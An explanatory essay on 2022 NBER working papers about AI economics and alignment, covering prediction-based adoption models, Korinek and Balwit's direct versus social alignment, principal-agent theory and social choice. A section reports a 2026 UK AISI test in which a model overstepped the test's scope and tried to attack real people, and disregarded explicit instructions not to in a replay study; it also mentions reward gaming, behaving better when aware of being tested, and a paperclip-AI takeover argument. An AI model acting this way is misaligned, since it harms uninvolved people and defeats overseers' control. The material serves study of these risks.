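# NBER Working Papers on AI in 2022: Economics and the Alignment Problem

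## How economists understood AI in 2022

In 2022 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American nonprofit research organization, circulated a group of working papers on the economics of artificial intelligence. Most dealt with familiar economic subjects, such as which firms would adopt AI and what would happen to the workers it replaced. One paper, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, instead addressed the alignment problem, a subject from AI research that concerns how to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

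The NBER, founded in 1920, is a network of more than 1,900 academic economists based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It posts about 25 new working papers every Monday, or roughly 1,200 a year. Economists circulate working papers for comment before journal publication, which can take years. The papers are not peer-reviewed, and the NBER does not allow policy recommendations in them. Authors may still work out what an ideal government would do within a model, as some did in 2022.

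The year's main papers on AI were these:

- **February.** Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used online job postings to judge which new technologies might spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. They rated machine learning and related data science relatively likely to do so.
- **April.** Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, modeled what happens when some of many competing firms can predict demand. A companion paper, Gans's *AI Adoption in a Monopoly Market* (2022), covers a single seller.
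- **May.** Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separated an AI system's service to its operator from its effects on everybody else.
- **June.** Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, examined whether firms automate too fast when displaced workers have trouble borrowing.
- **June.** Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, considered a future in which machines drive down the value of human labor.
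- **June.** Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, analyzed when a firm gains by replacing fixed routines with AI predictions.

Later in the year another group of economists reported survey evidence on how many American firms had adopted AI.

### AI as cheaper prediction

Economists had two views of AI. One was that AI is a form of automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. Agrawal and two colleagues, all at the University of Toronto, called this the dominant view and argued for the other. They wrote that the improvement over the previous decade had been in machine learning, a branch of statistics that produces predictions. Their view shaped three of the papers listed above, and they were among the organizers of the NBER's AI conference.

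A prediction in this sense can be a guess about the present, such as which of today's credit card transactions are fraudulent or what a visitor to Amazon wants to buy. Machine learning improves these guesses. With good guesses, a firm can decide case by case where it used to do the same thing every time. People still have to judge what to do with the prediction.

In their introduction to an earlier NBER volume, the Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had noted that computer scientists and philosophers thought artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, was feasible. In their June 2022 paper, they set this aside as a goal the field had not achieved. Even the effects of prediction had come slowly. Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute in 2022 that when their book on the subject came out in 2018, they thought a revolution was about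 to start. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later borrowed the three economists' name for this period of waiting, "the between times".

The prediction view suited much of the software that firms were buying in 2022. It suits current systems less well because they also write programs and carry out long tasks on their own.

### Rules, protection and prediction

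The June paper by Agrawal and colleagues is a theory of when a firm will use AI. A firm that cannot tell good days from bad ones follows a rule of taking the same action every day. To make that rule less risky, it spends money on "protection", which makes a bad outcome less likely, or on "insurance", which reduces the harm if one happens. Fire-resistant building materials are protection, and the fire drills that the Paris fire department held for Notre-Dame cathedral were insurance. Prediction is another way to handle the same risk.

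Good existing protection weakens the case for AI. In an invented example, a shop has a bad day 20% of the time and loses 30 each time if it has no protection. Protection costs 4 a day. Going without it would cost 6 a day on average (20% of 30), so a shop with no forecast buys protection every day and spends 4. With a perfect forecast, the shop buys protection only on the bad days and spends an average of 0.8 a day, a saving of 3.2. If protection costs only 1 a day, the shop spends 1 without the forecast and 0.2 with it, so the forecast saves just 0.8.

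The model itself allows for imperfect predictions and for a firm that has already paid for its protection and insurance. The firm earns R when its action suits the day and a smaller amount, r, when it does not. Its usual action is right with probability p. Existing protection raises that probability by x, and existing insurance adds Δ to the bad payoff. An AI prediction is right with probability e, and acting on it costs the firm λ in time and attention. The firm adopts AI if

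(e − p − x)(R − r − Δ) ≥ λ

The first bracket is how much more often the firm gets things right with AI than without it. The second is what a mistake still costs. Suppose the usual action is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, a mistake costs 30 and attention costs 2. Without protection or insurance, AI is worth 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, which is more than attention costs, so the firm adopts it. If protection has already raised the 80% to 90%, AI is worth only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than attention costs, so the firm keeps its rule.

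A firm making all its choices from scratch would drop protection once it relied on predictions. Excellent predictions make insurance less useful, but if predictions are only just good enough to act on, the firm may want more insurance than before, to cover the times when the AI is wrong.

Effective protection also hides the risk it guards against. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with the story of the three little pigs, in which people keep building brick houses because the building code requires them, even if the wolves have gone. In a more practical example, many airport terminals offer so much shopping and entertainment that travelers mind waiting less, which makes the value of predicting when to leave for the airport less obvious. Firms may miss a use for AI because they no longer notice the uncertainty.

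High stakes also favor rules. A bad recommendation loses Amazon a sale, while a harmful post that gets past Facebook's AI may drive users away. The economist Timothy Bresnahan had used this contrast to explain why Facebook employs so many human moderators. The model supports the general point that a larger possible loss lowers the return to adopting AI.

Adopting AI can also make coordination inside a firm harder. Factory managers can plan around a price that never changes, but once pricing follows an AI forecast, they have to guess unless the firm pays for better communication. Agrawal and colleagues call this the AI bullwhip effect. In one of their worked cases, a firm that adopts demand prediction holds more inventory than it did under its old rule, despite having better information.

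All of this is theory. The three economists proposed comparing firms' spending on protection and insurance before and after adoption, but did not do it. The model also includes only the firm's payoffs, while Gans's April papers include rivals and customers.

### What one firm's AI does to others

Gans's competitive model has many small firms that sell the same product and must hire workers before they know how strong demand will be. Their capital is fixed in the short run. A firm with AI knows demand in advance, so it hires more workers when the price will be high and fewer when it will be low. This raises its profit, before counting the cost of the AI. Its rivals lose if the firm's average output goes up, and gain if it goes down.

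Whether a firm's adoption of AI hurts or helps its rivals depends on α, the weight of variable inputs, such as labor, that a firm can change at short notice. Adoption hurts rivals when α is above one half and helps them when it is below. This is because a firm's best output is proportional to the price raised to the power α/(1 − α). Suppose the price is 1 or 3 with equal odds. When α is two thirds, the power is 2, so the adopter produces 1 or 9, an average of 5, while a firm without AI plans for the average price of 2 and produces 4. The adopter therefore adds to supply, which lowers the market price and hurts rivals. When α is one third, the power is one half, and the adopter produces about 1.37 on average, compared with 1.41 for a firm without AI. This slightly lower supply raises the price, so rivals gain without having spent anything.

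Below that line, too few firms adopt AI to maximize the industry's total profit, because each firm ignores the benefit of its adoption to the others. Above it, Gans concludes that all firms adopt once adoption pays for the first. That seems too strong at the boundary, where α is one half. In Gans's example, the gain from adopting there shrinks by more than half as adoption spreads from one firm to the whole industry, because adopters smooth out the price swings that made prediction valuable. A firm would not adopt if its cost fell between the first adopter's gain and the gain when every firm adopts. Non-adopters may also get some information without paying for it, since they can infer that demand is probably strong if adopters start hiring and wages jump.

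Consumers in this model gain in the short run if α is at least one third. In the long run, when capital can adjust, average prices are lower with AI.

A monopolist always earns more with better prediction, but its customers may not benefit. In the second model, Gans shows that the effect on customers depends on which decisions the firm could already delay until it knew demand. If a firm sets its price first and then makes goods to order, the fixed price protects buyers when demand is strong, but AI lets the firm charge more at those times. When weak and strong demand are equally likely, profit rises by about 0.063 in the model's units, which is less than the roughly 0.094 that consumers lose.

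A firm that makes goods to stock fixes its quantity first and lets the price adjust. AI lets it produce more ahead of strong demand, and Gans finds that consumers gain if production is cheap enough. The working paper reports that they lose if production costs more, but this seems to be a slip. Its formula for consumer surplus in this case uses half the average price times the quantity, instead of the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The standard calculation gives consumers a gain here too.

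In the make-to-order case, an AI system forecasts perfectly and does what its owner wants, but leaves society as a whole worse off. Gans did not describe this as an alignment problem, but a month later Korinek and Balwit gave economists terms for classifying it as one.

### Alignment in economic terms

The alignment problem begins with the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets, and it never finished the race.

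Economists had long studied a similar difficulty between people, which they call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent with different interests, and the principal cannot observe or specify everything that matters. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for instance, they will teach to the test.

Delegation can also affect people who are neither principal nor agent. An externality is an uncompensated effect on people who did not agree to it, such as smoke from a factory. A pecuniary externality works through market prices. In Gans's competitive model, for example, an adopter pushes the price down and its rivals lose profits. Economists often treat pecuniary externalities as less serious, because under textbook conditions a lower price moves money from sellers to buyers and wastes nothing. This argument is weaker when people cannot borrow or insure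 themselves, which is why these effects matter for displaced workers.

Economists weigh one person's gain against another's loss using a social welfare function, a rule that gives each possible outcome one score for how good it is for society. Suppose one policy leaves two people with incomes of 10 and 2, and another leaves them with 7 and 4. The first policy scores higher if the rule adds up incomes (12 against 11), but the second scores higher if the rule counts only the poorer person's income (4 against 2).

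Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connected these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), four years before Korinek and Balwit. They pointed out that economics already had a theorem about alignment. If people can trade everything that matters and markets are perfectly competitive, trade leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Such a market maximizes a social welfare function, but one that gives little weight to people who start out with little. A society also can't derive a coherent social welfare function from individual preferences alone. It has to make a collective judgment about which values count, and some people will disagree with the result.

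Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly compare contracts with the reward functions that specify which outcomes AI systems should aim for. No contract covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. The two therefore treat faulty rewards as normal and look for ways to design well despite them. One lesson from contract theory is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure, such as a self-driving car's speed, so that the system does not neglect what is hard to measure, such as consideration for other drivers.

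Contracts between people work despite their gaps because laws and customs fill those gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated this with a robot that moves boxes across a room. If its reward covers only moving the boxes, the robot will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract also covers only the boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that the employer and the community would object to breaking it. They conjectured that robust alignment would require AI systems to interpret a community's norms in this way, and that a fixed list of values written into each system would not be enough. They proposed a research program but no method for carrying it out.

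*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018), an earlier NBER working paper, considers philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that seizes all the world's resources to make paperclips. Gans described the human problem of controlling such an AI as a superintelligence version of the principal-agent problem, and argued that the AI would face the same problem. To become more powerful, it would have to switch on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. The second AI would then be stronger and could take the first one's resources, so the paperclip AI would choose not to switch it on. This offers limited reassurance because it assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with their own goals, and an AI that could strengthen itself directly would not have this reason for restraint.

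Existing principal-agent theory does not settle how dangerous advanced AI would be. Its models usually assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent and that courts can enforce the contract, and they rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. Such models exclude disasters caused by actions that nobody foresaw, so the absence of these disasters from the models is not evidence that they cannot happen.

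### The September 2022 conference

The program of the NBER's Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Toronto on September 22 and 23, 2022, gives a fair picture of what economists were discussing. The first day included papers on automation at AT&T in the twentieth century, the effect of self-driving trucks on trade between states, AI and auction design, and a decision-making tool for child protection workers. The second day was entirely about health care, from doctors' use of algorithms to the regulation of medical AI.

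No session title mentions alignment. Agrawal and colleagues use the word in their June paper, but to mean coordination between two tasks within a firm. The program came closest to Korinek and Balwit's concerns in an hour-long panel on the Korinek-Juelfs and Beraja-Zorzi papers, both about how automation affects workers. The NBER series returned to AI's most serious risks in November with *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which weighs faster economic growth against the danger to human existence.

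## When an AI system fails its operator

Korinek and Balwit wrote their May 2022 paper, *Aligned with Whom?*, as a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Korinek was an economist at the University of Virginia and also worked at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and GovAI, an AI policy research group. Balwit was at Oxford. The chapter has no formal model or data and argues mostly through short invented examples. They say an AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, counting everyone it affects.

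The two authors complained that writers on alignment often left it unclear whose goals they meant. They found two definitions clear enough to classify. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called an AI aligned with an operator if it tries to do what the operator wants, which is largely direct alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the problem, described what people would wish for if they knew more and "had grown up farther together", which is a form of social alignment. Elsewhere, Christiano wrote of "human interests" without specifying which humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of objectives that match "our own", and the author Brian Christian wrote of "our norms and values". The researcher Evan Hubinger wrote of actions that "we" would judge bad or catastrophic.

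This vagueness matters most when people's interests conflict. An employer and a rejected applicant, for example, may want different things from a hiring system, whereas people would object to an AI system that threatened to kill everyone, whoever "we" are. Korinek and Balwit's word "operator" is similarly vague, since it covers whoever creates, runs and controls the system. They acknowledge in a footnote that these could be different parties. With today's language models, they often are. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a customer types in the request.

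### From a wish to an action

People delegate a task to an agent because the agent knows more, can do more or has more time. The agent needs some freedom to use these advantages, but that freedom also lets a misaligned agent do damage. Korinek and Balwit count an AI system as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By this definition, a robot may be an agent while it is working but just a piece of metal when its owner scraps it.

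The operator ultimately cares about what the system does. For its actions to match the operator's wishes, the operator must identify the right goal and convey it to the system, which must then translate it into suitable actions. Direct alignment can fail at any of these steps.

Identifying the goal is hard because people want many things at once and weigh them against each other without noticing. In one of the chapter's cases, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize the time and attention that users give a social network. He is dismayed when it also makes them more politically polarized. The system successfully pursued the goal Mark chose, but that goal was too narrow. A more powerful system would pursue it harder and do more harm to everything he left out.

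An operator may know exactly what he wants and still fail to convey it to an AI system. For example, Tim is getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. and tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the assistant calls his boss and wakes him. A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour.

The chapter's example of the last step, translating the goal into actions, is a system for screening résumés. Ted wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the system still picks up the bias in the remaining data through names, addresses and schools.

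Ted's precaution may achieve little, as a simple example shows. Suppose two groups of equal size and qualifications apply, and past employers hired 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. In each group, 90% live in their own group's neighborhood and 10% in the other's. A system given only the neighborhood will predict a hiring rate of 28% for the first group's neighborhood and 12% for the second's. The average score is then 26.4% for the first group and 13.6% for the second. Nearly two thirds of the original gap remains, and adding names and schools would restore more of it.

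It is debatable whether this is a failure of translation. Ted's system was trained to reproduce past decisions, and it did. He never gave it fairness as a goal, so one could equally call this a failure to convey the goal. Korinek and Balwit accept that the steps overlap. They mention that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's objective from the person's behavior, handles identifying and conveying together. They also note that some researchers would leave translation out of alignment altogether, so that a system that tries to do the right thing and crashes is faulty but not misaligned.

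### The same system, two diagnoses

The chapter gives two versions of Mark's recommender, with the same software and the same effects on users. They differ only in whether Mark minds the polarization it causes. Korinek and Balwit classify the version in which he learns about the polarization and does not change course as a failure of social alignment.

An outsider therefore cannot tell which failure occurred by examining the system alone. He also needs evidence of what the operator wanted. An operator facing criticism has a reason to claim dismay, so his later actions are better evidence than his words. The two failures can also occur together, because polarization harms other people whether or not Mark regrets it.

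The résumé screener changed categories in the same way. In 2022 it was a direct failure because Ted wanted to avoid bias. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek 2026), a set of slides for the American Economic Association's annual meeting, lists a screening algorithm that "maximizes screening efficiency but encodes bias" as a direct success and a social failure. This is consistent with the chapter, since the operator now wants efficiency. But the slide has no example of a system that fails its operator, because the recommender beside the screener also counts as a direct success.

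Whether a failure is direct or social affects who has to act. In the slides, the remedy is better engineering for direct failures and better institutions for social ones. Ted would pay an engineer to fix his screener, but an employer who cares only about efficiency has no reason to fix a social failure unless a law, a customer or a court provides one.

### Are incentives and programming the same problem?

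Economists usually take the agent's goals as given and ask how to reward it, while AI developers try to build an agent with the right goals. Korinek and Balwit argue that there is "a deeper equivalence" between the two. Fully specifying an agent's goals in a given environment also determines its actions, except when it is indifferent between options. They say one can also infer the goals from the actions. An employer who cannot remove a worker's dislike of hard work can offer a bonus that makes hard work the worker's best choice. The employer then gets the same result as if the worker enjoyed hard work.

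They add that the two situations differ less in practice than they seem to. Programmers also have to work around things they cannot change, such as old software or the design of a programming library. And people do sometimes "reprogram" each other, as when parents try to instill good goals in their children or military leaders try to inspire their troops.

The weak point is the inference from actions to goals. Suppose a warehouse robot stacks boxes neatly whenever its supervisor is in the room. Its goal could be neat stacks or the supervisor's approval, and its actions so far fit both. The difference appears when the supervisor leaves. To identify a goal from actions alone, one would have to see what the agent does in every situation that matters, including those that have not come up yet. Korinek and Balwit themselves observe that human behavior may not fit any consistent set of goals, and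 the same could be true of an AI system.

The usual economic model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the employer knows what the worker wants but cannot see how hard the worker tries. If the worker would work hard for any bonus over $20, a bonus of $25 is enough. An AI developer may instead have a complete record of what the system did but no reliable knowledge of its goals. Without that knowledge, nobody can calculate the right bonus. So the equivalence holds for an agent with known, stable goals, but it is little help in finding out what an agent's goals are.

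### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

In 2022 Korinek and Balwit thought AI systems would probably be unable to use common sense to resolve ambiguities. That part of the chapter is out of date. A current language model with access to the time, the contact list and recent messages could usually work out which "Jon" Tim meant, or would ask him. But a system that understands what its operator wants may still not do it.

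In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and it went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

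*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation. On a long task, a model periodically continues from a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

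The model needed about four additions, on average, before it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

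A model that answers a direct question correctly may not have been thinking about the harm while it worked. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favored completing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked in the replay, also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so its better behavior may not carry over to ordinary use.

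The model directly failed the institute, which was running it and had not sanctioned the attack. The failure also shows that the chapter's three steps don't distinguish between getting a system to understand a goal and getting it to adopt that goal as a guide to action. Conveying a goal requires both, and language models have made the first much easier. The replay also complicates the idea of inferring goals from behavior, because the model's answers suggest one goal and its actions suggest another.

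### When the right penalties teach the wrong lesson

In the NBER working paper *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) treat training an AI system as an incentive problem of the kind economists study. Their main example is a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can kill the patient, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to penalize it 99 times as heavily during training.

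The four economists compared this approach with a simpler one, in which they trained the system with equal penalties and applied the 99-to-1 weights to its predictions afterwards. They tested both on chest X-rays and standard sets of everyday images, training each version five times, and scored both by the 99-to-1 standard.

Applying the weights afterwards worked better on average in every test. For pneumonia, the average weighted error fell from 0.805 to 0.749, or about 7%. It fell by 27% when cats were the class to emphasize and by 15% for maple trees. The smallest improvement was 1.4%, for a lung finding called infiltration. The benefit was smaller for the final yes-or-no classifications, where two of the X-ray conditions showed no average gain.

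Their explanation is that a classifier has to do two things: learn how likely each diagnosis is, and choose what to report. Large penalties for missed cases produce the right choices but can weaken the incentive to learn. If q is the true probability of pneumonia, a system under 99-to-1 penalties does best to report

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a score of about 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. Because these scores are so close, training rewards the system less for telling the two patients apart.

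The measurements are more convincing than this explanation. Pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training cases, for which the formula gives about 23%, where better information still changes the score a great deal. Infiltration appeared in 10.5%, for which the formula gives about 92%, where the incentive to learn should be weaker. Yet weighting did the most damage for pneumonia and the least for infiltration. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. Some other mechanism may contribute, such as a system relying too heavily on a small number of pneumonia images.

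The result still adds to Korinek and Balwit's account by showing a case in which the operator knew the goal and stated it exactly, but the system performed worse because of how the goal was used in training. It also supports part of their equivalence claim, since economists found a flaw in a common engineering practice by thinking about incentives. The experiments cover only classification, so they do not show whether this happens in systems that carry out long tasks.

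### Delegating without knowing the AI's goals

An operator who cannot discover an AI system's goals can still limit how much depends on them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which facts about patients to show an AI before it advises on treatment. The AI's goal is either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and the designer does not know which. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and rejects any report that conflicts with that figure.

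Their main result is that the designer should reveal facts that single out rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave everyone else in one pool. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals only one fact, which separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. A hostile AI can get that 1% treated wrongly. It cannot do the same to the 99%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which the designer knows is false.

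A hostile AI has more room to lie when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. If the designer reveals a fact that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a helpful AI may be able to identify exactly the 40% who need treatment. A hostile AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the larger group, even though in the worst case nobody in it needs treatment.

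The designer's best choice depends on the chance that the AI is hostile:

| What the designer reveals | Average payoff per patient, best case | Average payoff per patient, worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| A fact that singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

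When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the middle option is never the best choice by this calculation. The designer does best to trust the AI fully if it is more likely helpful than hostile, and otherwise to show it nothing. Revealing a smaller share still makes sense for a designer who wants to limit the worst possible loss.

Fudenberg and Liang assume a more hostile AI than most operators are likely to face. Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish its task, and the replay shows no sign that it wanted to hurt the institute. But their model is too optimistic in another respect, because its AI only gives advice, which the designer can check against reliable figures. An agent with internet access can act before anyone checks what it is doing.

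Another option is to limit the task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that delegating certain kinds of decisions to an AI can be rational even when its values differ moderately from the operator's, if it is accurate enough or can do enough that the operator cannot. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. A hospital could reasonably let an imperfectly aligned system read X-rays but not set the budget.

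## When an AI system serves its operator and harms others

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit mention systems that spy on people, trick shoppers into buying things or unfairly reject loan applicants. The operator may be satisfied with all of these because the harm falls on someone else. Social alignment requires the system to take these effects on others, or externalities, into account, but not to eliminate them, since a valuable system may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Some externalities are good. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery, for example, may benefit the public far more than its developer.

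Weighing these effects requires some idea of what society wants. The chapter begins with an ideal case and then discusses how much of it could be achieved in practice.

### The ideal case

Ideal social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit call it, depends on two assumptions. First, society has complete and consistent preferences. For any two things the system could do, society either prefers one or considers them equally good, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Second, society itself creates, runs and controls the system. Society is then the operator, so only the problems of direct alignment remain.

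A perfectly altruistic private operator could achieve the same result. He would care about everyone else's welfare as much as his own and carry out society's preferences, so a system that served him would also serve society.

Korinek and Balwit warn that an operator who tries to serve society can become a dictator, imposing his own idea of the common good on everyone else. He may be wrong about what society wants, or may not adjust when society changes its mind. The danger is greatest where no democratic process can correct him.

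### Three people and three designs

An invented example shows why good intentions are not enough. An operator can build a system in three ways, which affect him and two other people as follows:

| Design | Operator | Second person | Third person | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

An operator who cares only about himself picks A. The chapter gives two main examples of social welfare functions. The utilitarian one ranks the options by total welfare, which puts B first. The Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person, which puts C first.

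Choosing C over B gives up 2 units of the total to raise the worst-off person from 1 to 4. All three people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to make that trade. Counting externalities therefore does not settle the choice. An altruist who gives everyone equal weight would build B, even in a society that would rather have C.

Compensation helps only partly. If the payoffs are money, the second person could pay the operator 2 to build B instead of A, leaving the three with 11, 3 and 1, which is better for each of them than A. But this deal assumes that the operator was entitled to build A. If the starting point is C, everyone gains from building B and dividing the money 6, 4.5 and 4.5. No division of B's total of 15 leaves everyone at least as well off as under both A and C, since that would take 18. So people would still have to agree on the starting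 point, and money may not make up for some harms, such as a loss of privacy.

### Why voting may not settle it

In this example, B wins a majority vote against both A and C by two votes to one. Other preferences can leave no majority winner, as the French mathematician Condorcet observed in 1785. Suppose one person ranks the designs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever design they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

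In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking for society, whatever the individual rankings are. If such a rule puts one option above another whenever everyone does, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, then there is one person whose preferences always prevail.

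Korinek and Balwit describe this as a property of every method of combining preferences except dictatorship, which is slightly too broad because Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. Adding up payoffs also uses the size of each person's gain, so the theorem does not apply, but this method requires a justification for measuring different people's welfare on the same scale. In a footnote, they also say that adding up utilities may select an outcome when another would be better for some people and worse for nobody. This cannot happen for a fixed group of people, because the better outcome would also have the higher total.

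### Settling for partial agreement

Since complete social preferences are unattainable, the chapter uses a partial ordering instead. People may agree that A is better than B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. In this weaker sense, an AI system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings society agrees on. Where people disagree on the ranking, they may still accept that operators should be free to choose, as they are when designing a new product. Other choices will be contentious whatever the operator does, and Korinek and Balwit leave these conflicts to governance.

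If agreement means unanimity, the people in the three-design example don't agree on how to rank any two designs. The operator prefers A to both alternatives, which the other two people prefer to A, and the third person prefers C to B. A system built to design A therefore contradicts no unanimous preference and counts as socially aligned, even though A is the worst design for the other two people and neither welfare function ranks it first.

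Korinek and Balwit suggest relaxing the standard to "near-universal agreement". This ranks more pairs, but it can bring back Condorcet's circle. Suppose ten people rank ten options. The first person ranks them from 1 to 10. The second starts with 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts with 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten people then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on until nine prefer 10 to 1. MacIver (2017) gives the general version of this example in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*

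The required majority depends on the number of options, according to a result by Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*. As Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, report it, n people choosing among D options are sure to have a stable choice only if a change requires more than

n × (D − 1)/D

votes. For ten people and ten options, this means more than nine votes, so all ten must agree. A 95% requirement can fail once there are 20 options, and an AI system may have far more than that.

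In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that never produce a circle and meet Arrow's other main conditions. They proved that when there are more options than people, such a rule must let at least one person veto a certain number of the comparisons between options. As the number of options grows, that person can veto nearly all of the comparisons.

These circles may be rare in practice. In MacIver's simulation of random three-candidate elections, about 6% had one, and fewer than one in a thousand did when a win required more than 59% of the vote. But real opinions are not random, and someone who chooses the options can choose them to create a circle. Pongou and Tondji also cite a result by the economists Caplin and Nalebuff that requiring a majority of just under 64% prevents circles if people favor the options closest to their own ideal and those ideals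 do not divide into separate camps. A polarized society may not meet the second condition.

A more common difficulty is that society reaches no decision. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that requiring a large majority for every option leaves many choices undecided. Letting a default win instead gives it an advantage that may be arbitrary. With AI, the default will often be whatever the operator wants, which in the example is A.

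Goodin and List illustrate a middle course with a drug whose benefits and side effects are both mild. The state would approve the drug if it were 90% certain that the drug worked, and ban it if it were 90% certain that the drug did more harm than good. Otherwise, shops could sell it without official approval. A government could treat low-stakes AI products the same way.

### What rights can do

The best reply to these objections is that society does not need to rank everything. Korinek and Balwit observe that rights protect certain freedoms and leave other choices open. Their examples are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law, which gives people new rights over information about them.

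Prohibiting an option doesn't require comparing all the others, so it does not create a circle. In the three-design example, a right to a payoff of at least 1 rules out A, and the operator then builds B, his best remaining choice. A right to at least 4 would leave only C. Society still has to decide how strong the right should be, and conflicting rights could rule out every option. But agreeing on rights is a much smaller task than agreeing on a complete ranking. Widely shared prohibitions, such as those against killing or active discrimination, already guide many of the most important choices.

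### Companies, countries and the world

Whether an AI system is socially aligned also depends on whom one counts, and the chapter considers three levels. At the group level, a company's system may be good for the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers while taking customers from a rival. The rival suffers a large externality, but society generally permits lawful competition that benefits consumers, so the system can be aligned at the national level too.

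Countries matter because they make most laws. They also compete with each other, especially in military technology, so a system that serves one country may endanger others. There is less agreement at the global level, but Korinek and Balwit think almost everyone would accept some principles. For example, AI should not cause human extinction, and people should be involved in the most important decisions made by autonomous weapons. They add that nobody should develop an AI system that displaces all human labor without ensuring that people have enough to live on.

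They argue that larger groups agree on less. This is always true under unanimity, because adding a person can only remove points of agreement. But if near-universal agreement is enough, a large group can rank options that a smaller group within it disagrees on, or even override the smaller group. If 95 of a city's 100 residents favor a surveillance system and the five who live in the neighborhood it watches oppose it, the city has near-universal agreement even though the neighborhood is unanimously opposed. Rights can protect the minority here too.

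### The chapter's remedies

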